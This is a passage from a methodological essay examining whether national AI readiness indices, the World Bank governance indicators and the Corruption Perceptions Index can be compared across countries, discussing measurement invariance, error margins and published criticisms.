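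Formative indices can still have the comparability problem. Sokolov points out that a plain sum assumes there is no measurement error, that every item contributes equally, and that every item has the same scale and reference point in every nation. So invariance is required of each indicator rather than of the total. If a "national AI strategy" is a funded programme in one country and a ten-page brochure in another, and both earn the same points, the totals are less comparable as a result. Estimating the weights from data instead of fixing them doesn't help much, because the model then usually needs extra, reflective indicators before it can be solved, and the weights may depend on which ones the analyst picks.

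### What comparability can mean for a formative index

Sokolov proposes two grounds for comparing countries on a formative measure. One is a normative benchmark, a definition that stays the same whoever is being measured. Sokolov thinks political scientists have largely agreed on a definition of democracy, so a researcher can measure how far a population departs from it, even if the departures are unrelated. For example, people who think the army should replace a bad government may not also want clerics to interpret the laws.

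AI governance has no widely accepted benchmark. The nearest candidate is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Adeleke and colleagues map their indicators to it, but two of its policy areas, international cooperation and health, have no indicator. The Oxford index uses a looser benchmark, since Iida and colleagues accept that one government may pass AI laws while another relies on voluntary codes. Each index can apply its own definition consistently, but its scores are then comparable only as measures of that definition.

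The other ground is predictive validity. A formative score should correlate strongly with the things theory says it should, and Welzel and colleagues add that the total should do so better than any of its parts. This test would be quite easy to apply to an AI index. If a readiness score predicts government use of AI no better than the number of broadband subscriptions does, the other indicators add little.

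Sokolov shows algebraically that prediction is a weaker safeguard for rankings than for research. Let a country's observed average be its true average plus an error *u* that everybody in the country shares, such as one caused by a mistranslated question, so that a larger sample does not remove it. If *u* is unrelated to the other variables, it makes relationships look weaker than they are, so a researcher who finds one anyway is probably right. But the same error can put countries in the wrong order. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across countries and *u* has a standard deviation of 5. A regression slope then shrinks to 100 / (100 + 25), or 80%, of its true size, and two countries whose true scores differ by 5 points come out in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

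Readiness scores may not meet the condition that *u* is unrelated to everything else. Rich governments tend to put more documents online, so the error probably rises with income, and Fischer and colleagues' warning about bias that looks like validity applies here too.

In Sokolov's analysis of World Values Survey data, average religiosity explains 53.4% of the variation between countries in how far people think rule by religious authorities is essential to democracy, while a general tendency to agree with statements explains 25.7%. For army rule, a score for state repression explains 63.5% and the tendency to agree explains 20%. Sokolov concludes that real differences matter more than measurement error. That is fair, though the shares may overlap because they come from separate regressions. But a tendency to agree that explains a fifth to a quarter of the variation is still a serious problem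 for anyone ranking the countries.

There are also invariance tests for formative measures. In *Assessing the cross-national invariance of formative measures*, Diamantopoulos and Papadopoulos (2010) set out a step-by-step procedure and applied it to a three-country survey of how consumers see products from different countries. Sokolov finds such tests somewhat self-contradictory because they copy the three levels of the reflective approach, although formative measures do not share its assumptions. The tests also require data from respondents within each country, which a table of national scores does not contain.

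### Where more observations could come from

The most direct way to get more observations is to use the individual survey answers behind the scores. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) did this on a related subject, testing a scale of public support for military AI across nine countries. When loadings were held equal across countries, the comparative fit index fell by only 0.002, which supported comparing relationships between variables across countries. When intercepts were also held equal, it fell by 0.015, more than the usual standard allows, and the paper advises some caution in comparing national averages. A compiler who holds the raw answers could run the same test. Public First, for example, builds an index of AI in public services from a survey of public sector workers on topics such as their enthusiasm for AI and their training. The test covers only indicators that come from surveys, not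 a count of data centres or a mark for a national strategy.

For indicators that researchers code from documents, the coders could take the place of respondents. But the Global Center on AI Governance uses a different researcher for each country, so there is no way to tell whether a low score for Peru reflects a strict researcher or weak governance. Adeleke and colleagues reduce this risk with several rounds of review and consistency checks across countries, but these do not show how much risk remains. A better design would have every researcher code the same five dossiers from other countries alongside their own. Differences on the shared dossiers would measure strictness directly, but they would not show whether a researcher has less to find because the government in their assigned country publishes less.

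Repeated editions of an index are a third source of information. With six pillars and T editions, each country has 6T scores. The unknowns are six intercepts, six loadings and T readiness levels, minus two that the analyst fixes to set the zero and the unit. Two editions therefore give 12 scores for 12 unknowns, and three give 18 for 13. In principle, three editions compiled by the same method would be enough to test whether indicators work alike in different countries. But a country whose readiness barely changes provides almost no information about its loadings, and indicators such as the existence of a strategy change once and then stay the same.

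Compilers also keep changing the method, so only one of the Oxford index's eight editions has the six pillars. The Global Index on Responsible AI has had two editions, and Adeleke and colleagues advise against comparing overall scores between them. They compare only simple facts, such as whether a framework exists and whether it is enforceable, on the 14 indicators they could match. This is sound practice. If a country's error *u* stays the same from one edition to the next, it also cancels out of the change, so a well-matched comparison over time can be trustworthy even where the ranking in either year is not.

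### A test on the Oxford table

The last substitute treats countries as the cases and compares groups of them. The analyst asks whether the pillars are related to one another in the same way among African countries as among European ones, rather than whether a question works the same way for Japanese and Brazilian respondents. The table of 195 countries published by Iida and colleagues is large enough to show what this would involve.

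Under the United Nations' regional grouping, the table has 54 countries in Africa, 49 in Asia (including Taiwan and Palestine), 43 in Europe, 35 in the Americas and 14 in Oceania. A one-factor model with six pillars has six loadings, six intercepts and six error variances per region, or 18 unknowns. Each region supplies 27 averages, variances and covariances, which solves the identification problem but leaves too few countries per region.

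| Level of invariance | Unknowns, five regions | Countries per unknown | Unknowns, two income groups | Countries per unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 90 | 2.2 | 36 | 5.4 |
| Metric | 70 | 2.8 | 31 | 6.3 |
| Scalar | 50 | 3.9 | 26 | 7.5 |

A common rule of thumb is to have at least five cases per unknown, and many textbooks recommend ten or more. Oceania has fewer countries than the test has unknowns, and the analyst cannot enlarge the sample because there are no more countries. Splitting the world at the median income, into groups of 97 and 98 countries, makes the test workable but crude, because each group combines very different countries.

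The policy capacity pillar causes a separate problem because many countries share the same score. Eighteen score exactly 0, and four (Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom) score exactly 100. The 18 countries at 0 still differ widely on governance, from 1.39 in the Marshall Islands to 48.67 in Chad. Eight of them are in Africa, four in Oceania and none in Europe. A score of 0 can't fall further as readiness falls, so the pillar's loading will look weaker in Africa than in Europe even if the pillar works identically in both. The scores also come in steps, with twelve countries on exactly 4 and eleven on 15.5. A model for censored or ordered scores would handle this better than the standard one, but it would have more unknowns to estimate. Dropping the pillar would be easier but would remove much of what makes the index about AI policy.

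Filling in missing data could also distort a test of this kind. When compilers replace missing values with the average of similar countries, as Adeleke and colleagues do in their index, they make the countries in a group look more alike than they are. If the analyst then groups countries in the same way, part of the similarity within each group comes from the filled-in values.

If the analyst completes these steps and scalar invariance fails, the result would show that regions with the same overall level have different profiles. On a formative reading, that may be a real difference between the regions, since a poor region can have good laws and slow internet. A pass would be just as ambiguous, because the test cannot detect a bias shared by all six pillars, just as it cannot detect one shared by all the items in a survey. Neither result would show whether a particular country, such as China,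 is placed correctly.

Checking one indicator at a time is more modest and probably more useful. For each pillar, the analyst fits

x = a + b·R + c·G + d·R·G + e

where R is a country's average on the other five pillars and G is 1 for countries in the group of interest and 0 for the rest. If *c* is not zero, the pillar gives the group extra or missing points at the same level of R. If *d* is not zero, the pillar responds to R more or less steeply in that group. With two groups and six pillars this means twelve tests. With five regions it means 48, of which two or three would look significant by chance.

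Some differences are visible without a regression. The five Sahel countries (Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Mauritania and Niger) average 42.9 on governance, while the twelve Pacific island states other than Australia and New Zealand average 11.5. The lowest governance score in the Sahel group (Mali, 38.00) is above the highest in the Pacific group (Papua New Guinea, 27.81). But across the other five pillars, the Pacific states score higher, with 25.3 against 19.9.

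Sahel governments may have adopted more rules, or the coders may have given them credit for work by the African Union, which has endorsed an AI strategy for the whole continent. We can't tell which from the table, but it shows which pillar an auditor should check first, so the auditor can read the documents behind 17 scores instead of 195. A contrast this large is easy to find by searching for one, so it doesn't show that such gaps are common.

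In the Global Index on Responsible AI, one indicator very probably works differently in different groups of countries. Adeleke and colleagues cut a country's score if its government uses AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance. The evidence has to be public, and they acknowledge that it may be harder to find where access to information is restricted. If two governments use AI in the same way, the one with the freer press is therefore likely to get the larger penalty. An analyst could check this by comparing penalties with a measure of press freedom.

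### What researchers have tested so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement invariance test of a national AI governance or readiness index. The makers and users of the indices have tested other things. The closest published tests, such as Oksanen and colleagues' test of people's confidence about learning AI, concern individuals.

Adeleke and colleagues report the most thorough statistical audit of an AI governance index. They recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, with different weights, scales and methods of averaging, to see how far each country moved. This is a good test of how the index combines its indicator scores. But all 47 versions start from the same scores, so if a researcher missed half of a government's programmes, every version has the same gap.

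In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues compared five sources for about 149 countries, including the 2023 Oxford index, the IMF index and a United Nations index of online government. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently items move together, was 0.93, and a single component accounted for about 76% of the variance. They conclude that the indices reflect one underlying construct. These figures imply an average correlation of roughly 0.7 between the sources. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), however, reports average correlations of only 33% to 47% for major readiness and governance rankings.

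Even the higher figure is weak evidence of invariance. It is calculated across all countries, and in a sample that runs from Chad to Denmark, almost all measures that improve with wealth will correlate with each other. The sources could all separate rich countries from poor ones and still rank the rich ones in completely different orders. Calculating alpha separately for each income group would be a simple first check. A narrower sample avoids the problem of wealth but has too few cases to split. For example, Amaral, Naranjo-Zolotov and Bação ran a factor analysis of AI readiness using European Union countries as cases, and there are only 27.

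Researchers who build new indices often use partial least squares, which turns each construct into a weighted sum of its items and estimates how well the constructs predict an outcome. The method works with small samples and allows both reflective and formative constructs. *From Vision to Validation* (Albous and Anouze, 2025) used it to build an index of AI adoption for the six Gulf states. The paper surveyed 203 government employees, 32 to 35 in each country, with eleven items rated from 1 to 5. It treated technical infrastructure and organisational readiness as reflective. It treated the governance environment as formative, measured by one item on clear regulations and one on ethical and legal standards. Alpha was above 0.92 for every scale, and the model explained 70% of the variance in how respondents rated the benefits of AI.

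Albous and Anouze did not test invariance across the six countries, although they are among the few index-builders with the right kind of data. Their sample would hardly have allowed it, since a one-factor model of eleven items has 33 unknowns per country, about one for each respondent. But their cluster analysis suggests why invariance matters. Its clusters of 69 "high" and 134 "moderate" adopters matched the split between the 69 respondents from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and the 134 from the other four states. On the first infrastructure item, the published averages imply that the gap between these two groups of countries accounts for at least 45% of all the variation in answers. Much of the agreement between items may therefore come from this gap. Saudi and Emirati officials may work in better-equipped ministries, or they may give higher marks to everything, and either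 would produce the high alphas.

Albous and Anouze weight each construct by the strength of its link to perceived benefits, which gives 0.75 to infrastructure, 0.23 to governance and 0.02 to organisational readiness. A ministry that went from the lowest mark to the highest on organisational readiness would gain 1.6 points on the index, compared with 60 for the same improvement in infrastructure. Organisational readiness correlates at 0.84 with infrastructure, so the model can hardly separate their effects, and a weight of 0.02 is a poor guide to how much staff and leadership matter. As Sokolov points out, estimated weights also depend on the outcome the analyst chooses. The index was meant to start at 0 but runs from 20 to 100, because it multiplies a scale that starts at 1 by 20. *Evaluating Government Website Readiness* also uses partial least squares for its AI readiness index of government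 websites. It used 18 experts and 85 citizens to validate a framework that it applied to 14 jurisdictions.

Zhang and Khanam (2026) claimed in *Rethinking AI Governance* that no validated instrument yet existed for systematically comparing how governments approach AI. They scored 72 policy documents from eight jurisdictions, dated 2016 to 2025, on six dimensions. Their index passed every check of its validity over time and agreed with established benchmarks. The checks over time make it more likely that the scores track real changes in policy. Agreement with benchmarks is weaker evidence, because if other indices also give higher scores to governments that write long, explicit documents in a familiar style, a text-based index will agree with them for that reason. An average of nine documents per jurisdiction is too few to test whether the six dimensions work in the same way in all eight.

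## How the World Bank governance indicators are built and disputed

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators score more than 200 countries and territories on how well their governments work. They first appeared in 1999, and for most of the time since, scholars have argued about what they measure. At least two AI readiness indices have used them as inputs. Because the indicators rest on an explicit statistical model, it is possible to identify the exact assumption that lets their compilers put countries as different as Denmark and Chad on one scale.

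### From 35 sources to six scores

The World Bank builds its governance indicators entirely from existing sources, taking more than 400 questions from 35 of them, all of which record perceptions (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Fourteen of the sources are surveys of households or firms, such as the Gallup World Poll. The other 21 are expert assessments from organisations such as Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit.

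The team sorts the questions into six dimensions. Voice and accountability covers elections, the media and checks on government, and political stability covers the risk of violent or unconstitutional change. Government effectiveness covers public services, the civil service and policymaking, and regulatory quality covers rules that help private business develop. Rule of law covers courts, police, contracts and crime, and control of corruption covers the use of public power for private gain.

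The team then converts every score to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33. If one source asks several questions about the same dimension, the team averages the scores, so a source with twenty questions counts no more than a source with one. If a source skips a year, the team uses its last value.

The marks still aren't comparable, because some raters use the whole scale and others bunch their marks near the top. The team deals with this through an unobserved components model. For country *c* and source *k*,

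y(ck) = α(k) + β(k)·(g(c) + ε(ck))

Here y is the mark, and g is the country's true level of governance, scaled so that the world average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. α(k) is the mark that source *k* gives an average country, and β(k) is how much the mark rises when g rises by one unit. The error ε includes mistaken perceptions. It also arises because a source may cover only part of the concept, such as bribery among elected politicians but not among officials. Its variance, σ²(k), differs from source to source.

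The country's score is a weighted sum of its marks after conversion to the common scale:

score(c) = Σ w(k)·(y(ck) − α(k)) / β(k), with w(k) = p(k) / (1 + Σp)

where p(k) = 1/σ²(k) is the precision of the source. The standard error is 1/√(1 + Σp), and the published margin of error is 1.64 times that, which gives a 90% interval. Nobody can observe a source's error directly, so the model infers it from agreement. A source whose marks correlate strongly with those of the others gets a small σ² and a large weight.

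The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a typical country has about nine sources and that a score from one source has about twice the margin of a score from five. One can work out typical margins from these figures by assuming that all sources are equally precise. Each source would then have a precision of 3, because √(1 + 5 × 3) = 4 is twice √(1 + 3) = 2.

| Number of sources | Standard error | Margin of error (90%) | Score if every source puts the country at 1.00 |
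|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | ±0.82 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | ±0.41 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.19 | ±0.31 | 0.96 |

The 1 in the formula for the weights pulls every score towards the world average, most strongly where there are few sources. This is sensible for a best guess, because an extreme mark from a single rater is probably partly error. But as the last column shows, two countries with identical marks can end up with different scores because more organisations have rated one of them.

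### The assumption behind the common scale

The World Bank model has the same parts as the factor model for questionnaires, with α as the intercept, β as the loading and g as the construct. But α(k), β(k) and the variance of the error have no subscript for the country, so the compilers assume strict invariance, the most demanding level, for every source, and no step in the calculation tests that assumption.

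If one of nine equally precise sources scores every country in Central Asia half a unit too low, the model can only treat that half unit as error. Each source has a weight of 3/28, or 0.107, so these countries' scores drop by only about 0.05. Combining many sources therefore protects against the quirks of any one of them. If all nine sources score these countries half a unit too low, however, their scores drop by 0.48 and the published margin is still ±0.31, because the margin reflects how much the sources tend to disagree and leaves out any mistake that they all make.

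Local surveys do little to correct such a mistake. Afrobarometer interviews people only in Africa, so the team can't assume that the average country it covers is average for the world. Instead, the team estimates Afrobarometer's α and β by regressing its marks on the scores that the global sources give to the same countries. This makes the average converted mark equal to the average global score for those countries. Afrobarometer can therefore change how African countries rank against each other, but it has almost no influence on where Africa stands relative to Europe, even if the global sources underrate the whole continent.

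Researchers could look for some of these biases because the World Bank publishes the source data, except for a few commercial ratings that it releases only as averages. For each source, they could check whether its ratings differ from those of other sources by more in one region than in another. The founders of the indicators once ran a similar test, described in Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi's *Growth and Governance* (2006). They checked whether the gap between think tanks' ratings and firms' ratings varied with the political leaning of the government in power, and found that it generally did not. In the factor model, this means that the think tanks' intercepts generally did not shift between left-wing and right-wing governments. This is good evidence about ideology, but little evidence about region, language or income.

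### How far apart two countries must be

Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, use Guatemala, Zambia and Mauritius to show how to read the scores. Zambia scored higher than Guatemala on government effectiveness, but their 90% intervals overlapped, so Kaufmann and Kraay advise readers not to treat the difference as significant. Mauritius scored much higher than both, and its interval overlapped with neither.

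To see how much this rule affects a ranking, suppose one country scores −0.60 and another −0.30, with nine sources each. Their intervals run from −0.91 to −0.29 and from −0.61 to 0.01, so they overlap. If scores follow a normal curve, as the model assumes, about 23 of the 214 economies lie between the two countries. Intervals this wide separate only when the scores differ by more than 0.62, which is about 50 places near the middle of the table.

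Requiring that two countries' 90% intervals not overlap is stricter than testing their difference at the 10% level. If the errors for the two countries are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.19 × √2 = 0.27, so a gap of 0.44 is significant at the 10% level. A gap between 0.44 and 0.62 is therefore decent evidence that one country is ahead, even though the intervals overlap.

Across all years and dimensions, Kaufmann and Kraay found that 61% of pairs of countries had intervals that did not overlap. That supports broad comparisons, such as between the top and bottom thirds of the table, but gives much less support for comparing countries ranked close together, as rankings encourage people to do. Changes over time are even harder to establish. Only 0.2% of one-year changes were significant, compared with 7% of ten-year changes and 13% of changes over the 27 years from 1996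 to 2023. The overlap rule may be too strict for changes, since a rater's lasting misjudgement of a country affects both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Even so, a one-year rise in a country's score is almost always noise.

### The 2025 revision

In early 2023 the World Bank commissioned an outside review. According to the World Bank's *External Review of the Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), the panel asked for more data from the global South, clearer warnings about the scores' limits, and tests of how much the scores depend on single sources and on the weights. It also worried that credit rating agencies were using countries' ranks, which may be less relevant to creditworthiness than absolute levels of governance. A new team took over the indicators in 2025, released a revised version that December, and recalculated every score back to 1996.

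The team now screens sources more strictly, requiring documented methods and excluding data that a national government produces on its own. It therefore dropped a US State Department report on human trafficking and a database from the French development agency. It also dropped a source on corruption in Asia because the publisher had designed it for studying single countries in depth. The team added the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer. The first two meet the panel's request for data from the global South, but because they are regional surveys, they mostly change how countries rank within their regions. The screening also has a gap, because the team kept the Political Terror Scale, which academics code from State Department data.

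The revision also changed which questions belong to which dimension. The team split up composite measures, allowed a question to count towards two dimensions, and dropped 27 political indicators. It kept political questions only if published research linked them to economic or development outcomes and if governments could control the result. Freedom of association, satisfaction with democracy and international conflict were among the topics that did not meet these criteria. Scores with and without the 27 indicators correlate at 0.99.

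The more technical change is to the model. Each year, the original version re-estimated α, β and σ² and set the world average to zero, so if every government had improved by the same amount, no score would have changed. The revised version holds the three parameters constant from 1996 to 2024 and lets the world average vary. Jiang and colleagues can now report that regulatory quality and government effectiveness have improved worldwide, while rule of law and control of corruption show no clear trend.

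Fixing the parameters answers a fair criticism but adds another untested assumption, that each source is equally strict in every year. If executives everywhere became more critical of their governments, for instance because they had learned more about corruption from social media, the original model would have adjusted for the change, while the revised one would show a decline in governance. The data are not enough to tell whether governance declined or executives became stricter.

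Finally, the team replaced the old percentile ranks with a scale from 0 to 100. They run two hypothetical countries through the model, one with the best possible mark on every global source and one with the worst, and place real countries on the line between them. This is better than rescaling by the highest and lowest country in the sample, as the IMF does, because adding a country does not move the others. It also addresses the panel's concern about ranks.

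The scale is less absolute than its name suggests. A country with g = 0 gets a score of

100 × Σ(w(k)/β(k))·α(k) / Σ(w(k)/β(k))

which is a weighted average of α(k), the marks that the global sources give to an average country. The typical score in each dimension therefore depends on how hard the sources' questions are. The world average is in the low to mid 60s for political stability and at or below 50 for control of corruption, and Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that corruption has the greatest room for improvement. It may only mean that questions about coups and civil unrest attract higher marks than questions about bribes. Comparing one country's score on corruption with its score on stability runs into the same difficulty.

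The panel had asked how robust the scores are. Leaving out one source at a time gives scores that correlate at 0.96 or more with the full version, and weighting all sources equally gives 0.97 or more. These figures suggest that the broad pattern is robust, but ranks are less certain. When two sets of scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.97, a country's two scores typically differ by √(2 × 0.03) = 0.24, or about 20 places near the middle of the table.

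### Do the sources share their mistakes?

The model gives more weight to sources that agree with each other, even when they agree because they share the same errors. If two rating firms read the same newspapers, or each other's ratings, their scores will match and the model will treat both firms as precise. Kaufmann and Kraay accept that sources with shared errors should get less weight, and that nobody can separate shared error from shared accuracy, because neither governance nor error can be observed.

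Kaufmann and Kraay therefore looked for indirect evidence. They reasoned that commercial risk raters might copy one another but were unlikely to copy a survey of executives, so if the raters shared errors, they should agree more with one another than with the surveys. They compared four commercial raters with the executive surveys of the World Economic Forum and the business school IMD for every year since 2005. In five of the six dimensions, the raters agreed with one another no more than with the surveys, and their agreement did not grow over time.

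This is useful evidence against copying, but weaker evidence against the possibility that the sources share a general business view of the country. Kaufmann and Kraay chose these six sources because all of them take a business point of view. If executives and risk analysts get their impressions from the same business press, both kinds of correlation will be too high. The margin of error for nine typical sources would be ±0.55 instead of ±0.31 if their errors correlated at 0.3.

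Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007), in *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, collected eleven criticisms from four papers and rejected all of them. In response to the criticism that the sources may share errors, they argued that the sources may agree simply because they are accurate. But sources with the same errors would also agree, so agreement is not evidence for either side.

A related complaint is that the compilers compare countries whose scores come from different sets of sources. Kaufmann and Kraay see no conceptual problem, because each score is the best estimate from the data available for that country, and users who want a common set of sources can download the data. Their reply holds if the model is right that α(k) is the same everywhere, because the mix of sources then affects only the margin of error and the pull towards the average. But if some sources are generous to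 certain countries, a country's place depends partly on which sources rate it. The World Bank acknowledges in its answers to users that adding or losing sources typically contributes to small short-term changes in a score.

### Businesspeople and halos

The political scientist Marcus Kurtz and the sociologist Andrew Schrank argued in the *Journal of Politics* that the indicators reflect what businesspeople want, such as low taxes and light regulation, rather than what the public needs. They also argued that the ratings show a halo effect, in which raters see good government wherever the economy has recently done well.

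Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi replied in *Growth and Governance* that many of their sources have nothing to do with business, and that business opinion varies and is broadly similar to other people's. On government effectiveness, the World Economic Forum's survey of executives correlated at 0.74 with one other survey of firms but at only 0.43 with another. Across 23 African countries, the executive survey correlated at about 0.7 with Afrobarometer, which interviews ordinary citizens. Executives and citizens there largely agree on which governments are better, though a correlation cannot show whether either group rates a particular country too generously.

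The dispute over halo effects, or whether recent growth inflates governance scores, depended on how the regression was specified. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their critics' analysis for all six dimensions and seven years, and growth in the previous two years was associated with significantly better scores in 32 of the 42 regressions. They then used the logarithm of income per head, which fits the data better, and switched to an education measure that covers about 150 countries instead of about 100. With these changes, growth had a significant positive effect in six regressions and a significant negative effect in seven. When they went back to the critics' sample and added growth over the previous twenty years, the effect of recent growth on government effectiveness almost disappeared. They argue that good government lasts, and that countries that have had it for decades also tend to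 have grown recently.

That is a strong reply, but their last argument is weaker. They wrote that even on the critics' own figures, the halo accounts for only 1.6% to 5.6% of the variation between countries. But 5.6% of the variance corresponds to 24% of a standard deviation (√0.056 = 0.24), which again comes to about 20 places near the middle of the table. A bias of that size can be negligible for research on growth and still distort a ranking.

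### One concept, six or none

Other critics ask whether the indicators measure the concepts they are named after. Thomas (2009), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, argued that their construct validity had not been established, because the definitions had too little theory behind them and no one had shown that each indicator correlates with related measures and not with unrelated ones. Researchers and policymakers might therefore be using the wrong data, which is a more basic problem than using poor data.

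Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), in *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"*, answered that scholars have no agreed definition of governance, so requiring one would stop anybody from measuring it. They also thought it harmful to require that a measure show the correlations a theory predicts. They illustrated this with a deliberately absurd theory that corruption is lower in countries early in the alphabet. Their corruption score would fail this test, with a correlation of −0.06, while the alphabetical order of country codes would pass with 0.85. More seriously, anyone who believes that corruption holds back development will prefer the corruption measure that correlates best with income, and will then find evidence for that belief.

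The joke shows that a validity test depends on the quality of the theory behind it, which is a reason to use good theories. The same writers had relied on expected correlations when they cited the agreement between executives and citizens against the charge of business bias. But their warning about circularity is serious, and it now applies to the World Bank. The 2025 revision kept political questions partly because research linked them to economic outcomes, so a study that uses the new scores to show that governance helps the economy has some of its conclusion built in. The effect on scores is small, given the correlation of 0.99, but the revision still changes what "voice and accountability" means, and Thomas was right that the definition matters.

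Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, ran factor and path analyses on the six scores and concluded that the six appear to measure the same broad concept. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), in *Response to*, pointed out that high correlations are compatible with two explanations. A single quality, "good government", might produce all six scores, or the dimensions might be distinct and influence one another, as when a free press exposes corruption. Earnings and education, for example, are highly correlated but distinct.

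They are right that the correlations cannot settle what governance is, but a user who wants six separate scores needs evidence that the differences between them are meaningful, and the reply offers none. An advisory committee endorsed the six dimensions again in 2025, but its reason was that the concepts had remained stable in the literature. Counting one question towards two dimensions will also push the six scores closer together, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A claim such as "strong on regulation, weak on the rule of law" therefore needs a gap well beyond the margins of error of both scores. On the 0–100 scale, the two dimensions must also be equally hard to score well on.

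### Small differences with large consequences

In a 2006 study for the OECD Development Centre, Christiane Arndt and Charles Oman criticised using the indicators to distinguish between countries whose scores hardly differ. The World Bank can fairly reply that it prints a margin of error beside each score and tells users not to treat scores as different when their intervals overlap. Its page *What are the WGI?* recommends the scores as a starting point for broad comparisons and calls them "often too coarse to guide the design of specific governance reforms".

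Some users need more precise answers than that. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses the indicators together with others to decide which countries are eligible for its programmes. Eligibility is a yes-or-no decision, but countries just above and just below any cut-off will often have overlapping intervals. Kelly (2025) writes in *A Global Trust Index for Sovereign & Sub-Sovereign Assessments* that Moody's, S&P and Fitch rely heavily on the indicators when rating governments' debt. S&P's country risk scores are also one of the indicators' 35 sources, so one part of the company helps produce a number that another part uses.

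### What an AI index takes over

Index compilers that use these scores, as the IMF does and Oxford Insights did for its 2024 edition, also accept the assumption that every source treats all countries alike. The published tables leave out the margins of error.

If the two entries in the IMF's regulation pillar count equally, the World Bank scores make up an eighth of the IMF index. A margin of ±0.31, on a scale about five units long, is ±0.06 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, and about ±0.008 in the index total. That is almost as large as the 0.01 gap between Denmark and the United States, two leading countries on the index, and it excludes the uncertainty in the other ingredients.

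The IMF merges two World Bank scores into one entry. The World Bank itself refuses to merge its scores, because the result would be hard to interpret and because the dimensions share sources, which makes the margin of error difficult to calculate. The pillar's other entry draws on the World Economic Forum's survey of executives, which is also a source for the World Bank scores, so the two entries are not independent and some executives' answers count in both.

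The scores that the World Bank released in December 2025 end in 2024, and some of the survey answers behind them are older because the team carries them forward. The World Bank has also revised its earlier scores. Jiang and colleagues compared the old and new scores for 2023 and found that the choice and sorting of the data accounted for most of the differences in five of the six dimensions. The new model accounted for most of them only in regulatory quality. An AI index that used the old scores in one edition and the new ones in the next would show countries rising and falling because of the revision alone. To avoid this, its compiler would have to recalculate the earlier edition with the revised scores.

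## What the Corruption Perceptions Index teaches

The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International has published its Corruption Perceptions Index since 1995. The index shares several sources with the World Bank governance indicators but combines them with simpler arithmetic. Researchers can also test it by asking ordinary people whether they had to pay a bribe and comparing the answers with experts' views. Such a test is rare for governance scores.

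### From 13 sources to one score

Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) scores 182 countries and territories from 0 (most corrupt) to 100 (least corrupt). It combines 13 sources from 12 institutions, of which three are surveys of business executives and ten are expert assessments. It uses no surveys of ordinary citizens. One source, the World Justice Project, also polls the public, but Transparency International uses only its experts' answers.

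To put the marks on one scale, Transparency International converts each with the formula

score = 45 + 20 × (x − m) / s

where x is the country's mark from a source, and m and s are that source's mean and standard deviation in a baseline year. If a source has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a mark of 7 becomes 65. In the factor model, m does the work of the intercept and s that of the loading. Neither varies by country, so this index, like the World Bank's, assumes that each source judges all countries by one standard.

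Regional sources, such as the African Development Bank, need an extra step, as they do at the World Bank. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025) explains that the compilers first estimate the missing marks by regression on the sources with wide coverage. They calculate the mean m and standard deviation s from the completed table, then discard the estimates. A country's score is the simple average of its actual converted marks, and a country with fewer than three gets no score.

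Some sources use very coarse scales. The Economist Intelligence Unit scores countries in whole numbers from 0 to 4, so one step is worth about 16 points after conversion. For a country with eight sources, a one-step change by one analyst therefore moves the final score by 2 points. In the 2025 table, a country that slipped from 34 to 32 would fall from 109th place to 120th.

Before 2012 the index used only each source's ranking of countries, according to *Does the Evaluator Make a Difference?* (Hawken and Munck, 2011). A country could then lose points because others had improved, or because a source had added new countries above it. Fixing the mean (m) and standard deviation (s) used to rescale each source removed this problem, but it also made earlier scores incomparable with later ones. Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* therefore tells readers to compare only results from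 2012 onwards. The compilers had to reset the baseline for the 2024 edition, after the World Economic Forum changed how it aggregates its survey of executives. They report that the new parameters are statistically indistinguishable from those of 2012.

Comparisons between consecutive years are still weak. Four of the 13 sources in the 2025 edition supplied the same data as the year before. One of them, Freedom House's report on Central Europe and the former Soviet states, covers events in 2023, and Freedom House has since discontinued it.

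### How many places fit inside the error

Transparency International publishes a standard error with each score:

standard error = √((N − n) / (N − 1)) × σ / √n

The Corruption Perceptions Index calculates the error in a country's score from the number of sources that rate the country, out of 13, and the standard deviation of their converted marks. Denmark has eight sources with a standard deviation of 8.3, which gives an error of 1.88. Its score of 89 therefore has a 90% confidence interval from 85.9 to 92.1.

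The first factor in the formula, which Transparency International added in 2018 on the advice of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the errors smaller. It halves them for a country with ten sources and would reduce them to zero for a country with all 13, however much the sources disagreed. This is correct if the aim is to estimate the average a country would get from all 13 sources. If the aim is to estimate corruption, the 13 are only a sample of the opinions that somebody could have collected, and the published intervals are too narrow.

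The intervals around CPI scores are wide compared with the gaps between countries. In Transparency International's *CPI 2025 Ranking Table*, every country's interval overlaps with those of its neighbours in the ranking, and the interval for Denmark, in first place, overlaps with that for Singapore, in third. The United States scores 64, and its interval covers scores that rank from 24th to 37th. India's covers 81st to 99th. The Bahamas, with only three sources, could be anywhere from 17th to 49th.

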